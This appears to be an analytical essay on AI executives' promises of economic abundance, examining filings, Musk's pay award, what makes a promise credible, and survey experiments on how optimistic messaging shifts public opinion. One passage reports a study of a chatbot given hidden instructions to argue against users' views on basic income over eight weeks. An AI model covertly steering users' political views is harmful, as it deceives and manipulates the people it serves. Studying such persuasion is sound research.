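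The prospectus summary, as ChainCatcher reproduces it, states the company's belief that its fields will together cause "unprecedented global economic expansion" and usher in "an era of abundance". This is a claim about output and includes no promise of income for anyone. It also begins with "We believe", and US courts treat opinions differently from facts. A buyer who sued over it would have to show that the company didn't really hold the belief or hid facts that undermined it.

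SpaceX calls its own estimates of future markets "inherently uncertain and imprecise" in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and tells investors not to rely on them too much. Musk holds enough shares with ten votes each to decide any shareholder vote. SpaceX also has no plans to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. That is normal for a growing company, but it means even its shareholders have no promise of regular income from the abundance SpaceX expects.

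Anthropic's S-1 filing warned investors of the opposite of broad abundance, that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk factors take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's pre-listing filing. The length is weaker evidence of candor than the comparison with Meta suggests, because the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its own risk factors.

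Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in its filing to sound as normal as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone but investors. The law encourages this, since a prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares. A cook who may lose her job to AI has no comparable document, and nobody is required to write one.

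### Musk's pay and the robots

In September 2025, Tesla published a master plan built around the phrase "sustainable abundance", with the Optimus robot as a large part of it. Two months later, its shareholders approved a pay award that could give Musk about 424 million shares, or some 12 percent of the company, in twelve equal parts.

To earn each of the twelve parts, Musk has to meet one target for Tesla's market value and one for its operations. The value targets rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. One operating target is to deliver a million robots, three concern cars, driving software and robotaxis, and eight concern profit. So in principle he could earn eleven of the twelve parts without delivering a robot.

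His pay depends on robots mostly through the share price. Musk wants Optimus to supply most of Tesla's value, and a carmaker probably couldn't reach $8.5 trillion without something of that kind. Investors can pay more for the shares before the robots arrive, so a forecast that people believe can move him toward a value target. The award limits this, because the market value has to last for months and Musk must stay at Tesla for at least seven and a half years to keep any of the shares, and empty hype would probably fade before then.

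Elon Musk's award at SpaceX, which is not tied to robots, offers him a billion shares if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a human colony, according to *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026).

### The case for the people who make the promise

Altman was worried about jobs long before he had an AI product to sell. Smith notes that Altman warned in 2014 of "a new idle class" and explored basic income as a remedy. That was a year before he co-founded OpenAI and eight years before ChatGPT, so he probably didn't invent the concern to market chatbots. He later helped pay for a three-year trial of cash payments.

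Other leaders say things that seem to hurt them. Amodei's warnings have made his company unpopular with people who, in Smith's words, hear him as "making a threat". A skeptic can reply that the warnings also advertise, because an AI that could replace half of all junior office workers must be worth buying. The warnings probably do both, attracting employers and investors while frightening voters, so it is hard to know whether they hurt Amodei overall.

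Someone can have a motive for making a claim that is true. A surgeon earns money by operating, but the patient may still need the operation. Whether output will grow by 10 percent a year depends on robots, chips and power plants, not on who makes the forecast.

A speaker's motive changes how much a listener can learn from the claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that broad abundance is coming. If an executive would promise it 90 percent of the time if it were coming and 80 percent of the time if it weren't, then by Bayes' rule his promise should raise her estimate to only 53 percent. If a speaker with nothing to gain would make the promise 90 percent of the time if it were true but only 20 percent of the time if it were false, her estimate should rise to 82 percent. The executive may be just as honest and well informed, but she can't tell that from a promise he would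 probably have made anyway.

### Signs of a sincere promise

A reader can learn more from a promise if an insincere person would have too much to lose by making it. A stated amount and date help because people can then check whether the speaker was wrong. A commitment that costs money now, or that somebody else can enforce, helps more.

| Promise | Amount | Date | Cost to the speaker | Who could enforce it |
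|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's universal high income | None | None for the checks | None | Nobody |
| Altman's American Equity Fund (2021) | $13,500 a year per adult | About 2031 | 2.5% of company value a year, if it became law | Nobody yet |
| OpenAI's reported offer of shares | 1 to 5% of the company | None | Up to $42.5 billion | Nobody yet |
| Anthropic's framework for job losses | Few | Unemployment levels instead of dates | Possibly higher taxes | Nobody yet |
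| OpenAI's limit on profits (2019) | 100 times an early investor's stake | In force at once | Anything above the limit | The nonprofit's board |

The 5 percent of OpenAI that the company has reportedly offered would be worth about 300 times the $140 million that its circle planned to spend on politics through Leading the Future and its nonprofit. But the offer costs OpenAI nothing until the shares change hands.

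Anthropic's co-founders have made a different kind of commitment by pledging to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Few people would do that for publicity. But the pledge is better evidence of their attitude to their own money than of broad abundance, because they would choose the recipients and nobody would be entitled to a share.

This check can be unfair to honest people. Someone who doesn't know how quickly AI will spread may be right not to give a date, and Altman was being frank when he said he didn't think anyone knew what to do. A date can also mean little. Musk gives them freely, and Tesla has delayed Optimus several times, so a date from him is less reliable than one from a person who usually meets them.

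The limit on profits is the most revealing entry, because it specified an amount, took effect immediately and bound investors by contract. When OpenAI first took outside investment in 2019, it limited the return for its earliest backers to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured to raise money more easily, and it replaced the limit with a stake of about 26 percent for the nonprofit.

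The nonprofit may well be better off with the shares if OpenAI merely does well, because the limit on investors' profits would then never have applied. The limit would have mattered if early investors had made more than 100 times their money, which could easily happen in a world of AI abundance, so OpenAI gave up the arrangement that would have shared the most in the future its leaders predict.

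## Measure whether the promise changes what people accept

A promise that commits its maker to nothing could still make people more willing to accept layoffs or less eager for new laws. An ordinary poll can't measure this effect, because people who already like AI may be more likely to listen to its promoters. Researchers instead use survey experiments. They randomly choose some people to read a message, give others a different message or none, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large enough difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the message.

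### An optimistic speech

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the promise of abundance, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 read nothing, and the rest read one of three short speeches by an invented politician.

In the optimistic speech, the politician says automation and AI raise productivity, create jobs and leave workers the creative parts of their work, and pledges not to let "misplaced fears" hold technology back. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicts fewer jobs and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and pledges to protect workers. The balanced speech contains both forecasts and both pledges. Readers had to answer questions about their speech correctly before continuing.

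The table shows how each speech changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene (64% with no speech) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Give a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | No clear change |
| Would sign a petition (45% with no speech) | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

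Out of 1,000 people who read neither speech, about 640 wanted politicians to act. Reading the optimistic speech would lower that to 614, and reading the pessimistic one would raise it to 707.

The drop of 26 people is uncertain. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 5 points, and a simpler test that doesn't adjust for people's age, income or job can't quite rule out chance. Most of the drop came from the US, where demand for intervention fell by 5.7 points. It fell by 2.4 points in Germany, which could be chance, and didn't fall in Italy.

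But the effect came entirely from people who were pessimistic about AI and jobs before they read the speech. If the effect is real, an optimistic speech calms the people most likely to object. The petition results are consistent with this. About 17 percent of those who read nothing were willing to sign a petition to protect workers, and the optimistic speech lowered that share by 2.3 percentage points, or about one signer in seven.

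About 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the real signatures to the speeches, so nobody knows whether optimism also reduced actual signing.

All three speeches, including the optimistic one, also raised support for redistribution by about 3 points, in a group of policies that included a universal income, a higher minimum wage and better unemployment benefits. Talk of a growing economy may make people want a share of it, which would be a problem for a company that hopes the promise will make people patient. But the survey's design seems at least as likely an explanation. Respondents could tick as many policies as they liked, and only those who read a speech had to pass a quiz on it. Careless people tended to give up at the quiz, and those who stayed may have ticked more boxes. Support for education policies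 and for constraints on big technology companies also rose after every speech.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again. Those who had read different speeches no longer differed in the policies they wanted.

### Vague benefits and exact ones

The optimistic speech contained no numbers, and neither does Musk's promise of universal high income. An earlier experiment suggests that leaving out numbers may help a promise. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing new labor-saving technology.

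One group read only that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower pay. A second group read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices "could also decrease". The third group saw four tables with exact figures for jobs, wages and prices, which the researchers varied at random. Everyone then rated how far they agreed that the firm's decision was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

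| What people read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Harm only | 3.23 |
| Vague harm and benefits | 3.68 |
| Exact figures, all tables | 3.37 |
| Exact figures, price unchanged | 3.19 |
| Exact figures, price halved | 3.52 |
| Exact figures, worst case | 3.09 |
| Exact figures, best case | 3.60 |

The vague description raised the rating by 0.45 points over the harm-only story, while the exact figures raised it by 0.14. Even in the best case, where the firm halved its price, hired 150 skilled workers and let only 50 others go, people rated the firm no higher than the vaguely described one. Magistro and colleagues infer that people who get no figures imagine something better than the average table. In that table, prices fell by 21 percent, the firm lost 33 jobs overall, and pay for its remaining low-skilled workers dropped from $30,000 to $22,500.

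That is probably part of the explanation, but the two descriptions differed in more than precision. The introduction to the tables told people that factory workers would lose their jobs and that the rest would take a pay cut, while the vague version didn't mention pay. So some of the gap may come from the bad news itself, which people would have disliked even without figures.

Vagueness should help most when the details would disappoint. Suppose an executive says that everyone will be well off, and a listener pictures the test promise of $64,064 a year. She would probably like that vague promise better than one stating what Altman's American Equity Fund would pay, about $8,800 at today's values. If the plan really paid $64,064, she might well find the figure more persuasive than the slogan, so an executive with a generous plan would have good reason to publish the amount. No experiment has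 yet compared a promise of abundance with and without a dollar amount.

Price cuts of 20 to 50 percent improved the ratings more than anything else in the tables. Changes in the number of jobs came next, and wage cuts affected the ratings but raises did not. Cheap goods are therefore probably the most persuasive part of the promise. However, the respondents were judging other people's layoffs, and lower prices might persuade them less if they were losing their own jobs.

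None of this changed what people wanted the government to do. Magistro and colleagues asked about eight policies, among them a basic income, job guarantees and a tax on automation, and found no difference between the groups. All three groups favored retraining most.

Battiston and colleagues did find a shift, perhaps because they asked a broader question. People's views on whether politicians should do anything at all are easier to change than their views on whether politicians should bring in a basic income. The speeches Battiston and colleagues used also included a politician's pledge, whereas Magistro and colleagues described a single firm. Everyone in the earlier experiment read about job losses, so it can't show how people with no information would have answered.

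### A message about energy

A third experiment, on AI and the environment, roughly tests whether optimism lowers the demand for rules. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of 2,142 US adults a short text on how AI can save energy, for example in heating and cooling buildings. Others read about the electricity AI consumes, and a comparison group read neither text.

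On a scale from −100 to 100, the good news raised people's belief that AI will help the environment by about 21 points, and the bad news lowered it by 29. The good news also raised support for government subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling by 15 points. It lowered support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 4 points, which could be chance, and the bad news raised that support by 5. In the speech experiment, optimism raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points. So good news about AI seems to increase support for public funding more than it reduces support for regulation. The subsidy was for the same kind of technology that the good news described, though, which probably made the 15-point rise larger.

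The good news also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although the text was about buildings. It did not make them more hopeful about their own lives, their work or humanity. The bad news made them gloomier about humanity, by about 11 points.

### Whether repetition adds up

People in these experiments read one text once, whereas the public has heard about abundance for years. Magistro and colleagues think politicians who kept up a well-crafted message could move opinion further than their study did. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that scattered repetition did very little to change people's minds about UBI.

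They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, some of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of UBI whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Their views moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their views by 0.49 points on the same scale, and the vote by 21 percentage points.

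Most people probably meet the promise of abundance through brief items such as a headline or a clip from a press conference, which is more like the eight-week trial than the conversation. But four in ten users in the trial never saw the chatbot mention UBI, and on average it came up in only two or three conversations, so the trial can't show what constant repetition would do. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation. In a side test, where they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it, about 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later.

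### Whether people believe it

Polls measure whether people trust the promise outside an experiment. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, asked 2,716 people about the claim by leaders in government and the technology industry that AI will create "economic productivity that benefits everyone". According to the firm's report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 36 percent trusted the claim and 56 percent distrusted it, for a net trust of −20. The claim that AI won't cause widespread job losses was trusted even less, at −41.

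*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favors technology-led growth, objects that the survey is a Democratic messaging exercise full of leading questions. That is fair for some questions, such as one that offered a choice between helping workers and letting companies "profit while eliminating jobs". The trust questions are plainer, but they combine politicians with executives, so we can't tell which group people distrust, or whether they just find the claim implausible.

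Independent polls also find that Americans are more negative than positive about AI, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative answers than positive ones in all of them. Pew found 52 percent more concerned than excited and 9 percent more excited than concerned, but 37 percent chose the middle answer. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Critics outnumber supporters by almost six to one in the Pew poll but only about four to three in the October poll.

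It is therefore safer to follow one question over time. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level of 40 percent. Among adults under 30, however, the share is well above its 2023 level, having risen from 30 percent to 47 percent.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a steeper change between April 2025 and March 2026. The share of respondents who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share who expect it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. Only 30 percent of employed respondents worried that AI would make their own job obsolete.

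People believe some parts of the promise more than others. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 US adults about the next ten years, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16 percent a negative one. For the US economy, 19 percent expected a positive effect and 38 percent a negative one. Many people therefore already find Musk's favorite example, better medical care, believable. They are much more doubtful about the economic claims, and people without jobs would depend on those claims coming true.

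### What people would rather have

The promise of abundance is usually cash and free time, but Americans seem to prefer jobs and ownership. Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI. Creating good-paying jobs got 54 percent, and giving people money directly got 17 percent. The wording tilted the result toward jobs, because it described them as "good-paying" while the money would only cover "basic needs". Direct payments might have drawn more support if the amount offered had been $64,064.

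A separate Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 people about a world much like Musk's, in which AI and robots do almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, reports that the most popular answer to who should own the machines was every citizen, in equal shares. Trump voters were somewhat more likely to favor private ownership, but more of them still favored broad sharing. Most groups preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, but people who had voted Democratic in both 2020 and 2024 leaned toward the basic income. Few people saw the freedom to pursue their own interests as a good thing about such a world, and even among the young, who liked the idea more, the share was under 30 percent, so many people may hear Musk's promise that work will be optional as a loss.

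The public also supports stronger measures than the companies have offered, including, as Schena reports, a public fund that would hold half of AI companies' stock. Such support can collapse once opponents start to argue, so CSAIP, a group that helps develop policies for sharing the gains from AI, showed people short arguments for and against each policy. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents afterwards. Policies on jobs and training did best, ahead of income support, taxes and public ownership. CSAIP has an interest in these results, and a sentence of argument is much milder than a campaign. This support may also not carry over into votes, since 43 percent said they would sign a petition but only 3 percent did.

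### Why optimism can work while distrust grows

The experiments show that hopeful messages make people slightly more favorable to AI, yet polls show the public becoming less favorable. Both can be true because an experiment compares people who heard a message with people who didn't, at the same moment, while polls track public opinion over time as events change people's minds.

Suppose 64 percent of people want politicians to act on AI, and a year of news about layoffs and data centers raises that to 72 percent. If an optimistic speech still lowers the share by 2.6 points, 69.4 percent of those who hear it will want action. An experimenter would correctly conclude that the speech lowers demand for action, and a pollster would correctly conclude that demand is growing even among people who heard it. For the same reason, the industry's defeats in the midterms don't prove that its advertising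 had no effect.

People also hear both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, and the pessimistic ones have mostly had the stronger effect. In the speech experiment, the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced speech, which contained both forecasts, raised it by 4.0, about the net effect of the other two. If this holds outside a survey, a public that hears as much about lost jobs as about abundance will want more intervention.

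Who makes the promise also matters. Battiston and colleagues invented a politician, who had no shares to sell and no record of missed dates. Executives are in a weaker position. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a May survey of 2,064 adults, found that large majorities think AI companies promote the technology to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted medical and scientific advances. A listener who assumes the first two motives will discount a promise of high income, as she should under Bayes' rule. Brodeur and colleagues found almost no difference between a scientist and a journalist delivering the message about energy, but neither was selling AI. Someone with as many admirers as Musk might persuade his followers more than a stranger could, and everyone else less.

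Personal experience can outweigh any of this. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The true share is probably smaller, but someone who believes a friend lost a job to AI has a reason to doubt that everyone will benefit.

The experiments on jobs also predate today's AI, and it isn't clear which way that biases their results. In late 2024, about three in ten respondents had no clear opinion on what AI would do to jobs, and people without firm views are usually easier to persuade. More people have made up their minds since, which should make an optimistic speech less effective. But the optimistic speech worked only on pessimists, and there are more of them now.

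A new experiment could settle some of this by showing people a real executive's promise, either as a slogan or with a sum such as $64,064 a year, and questioning them again months later. It would need about 5,300 people in each group, nearly twice as many as read the optimistic speech, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 2.6-point effect.
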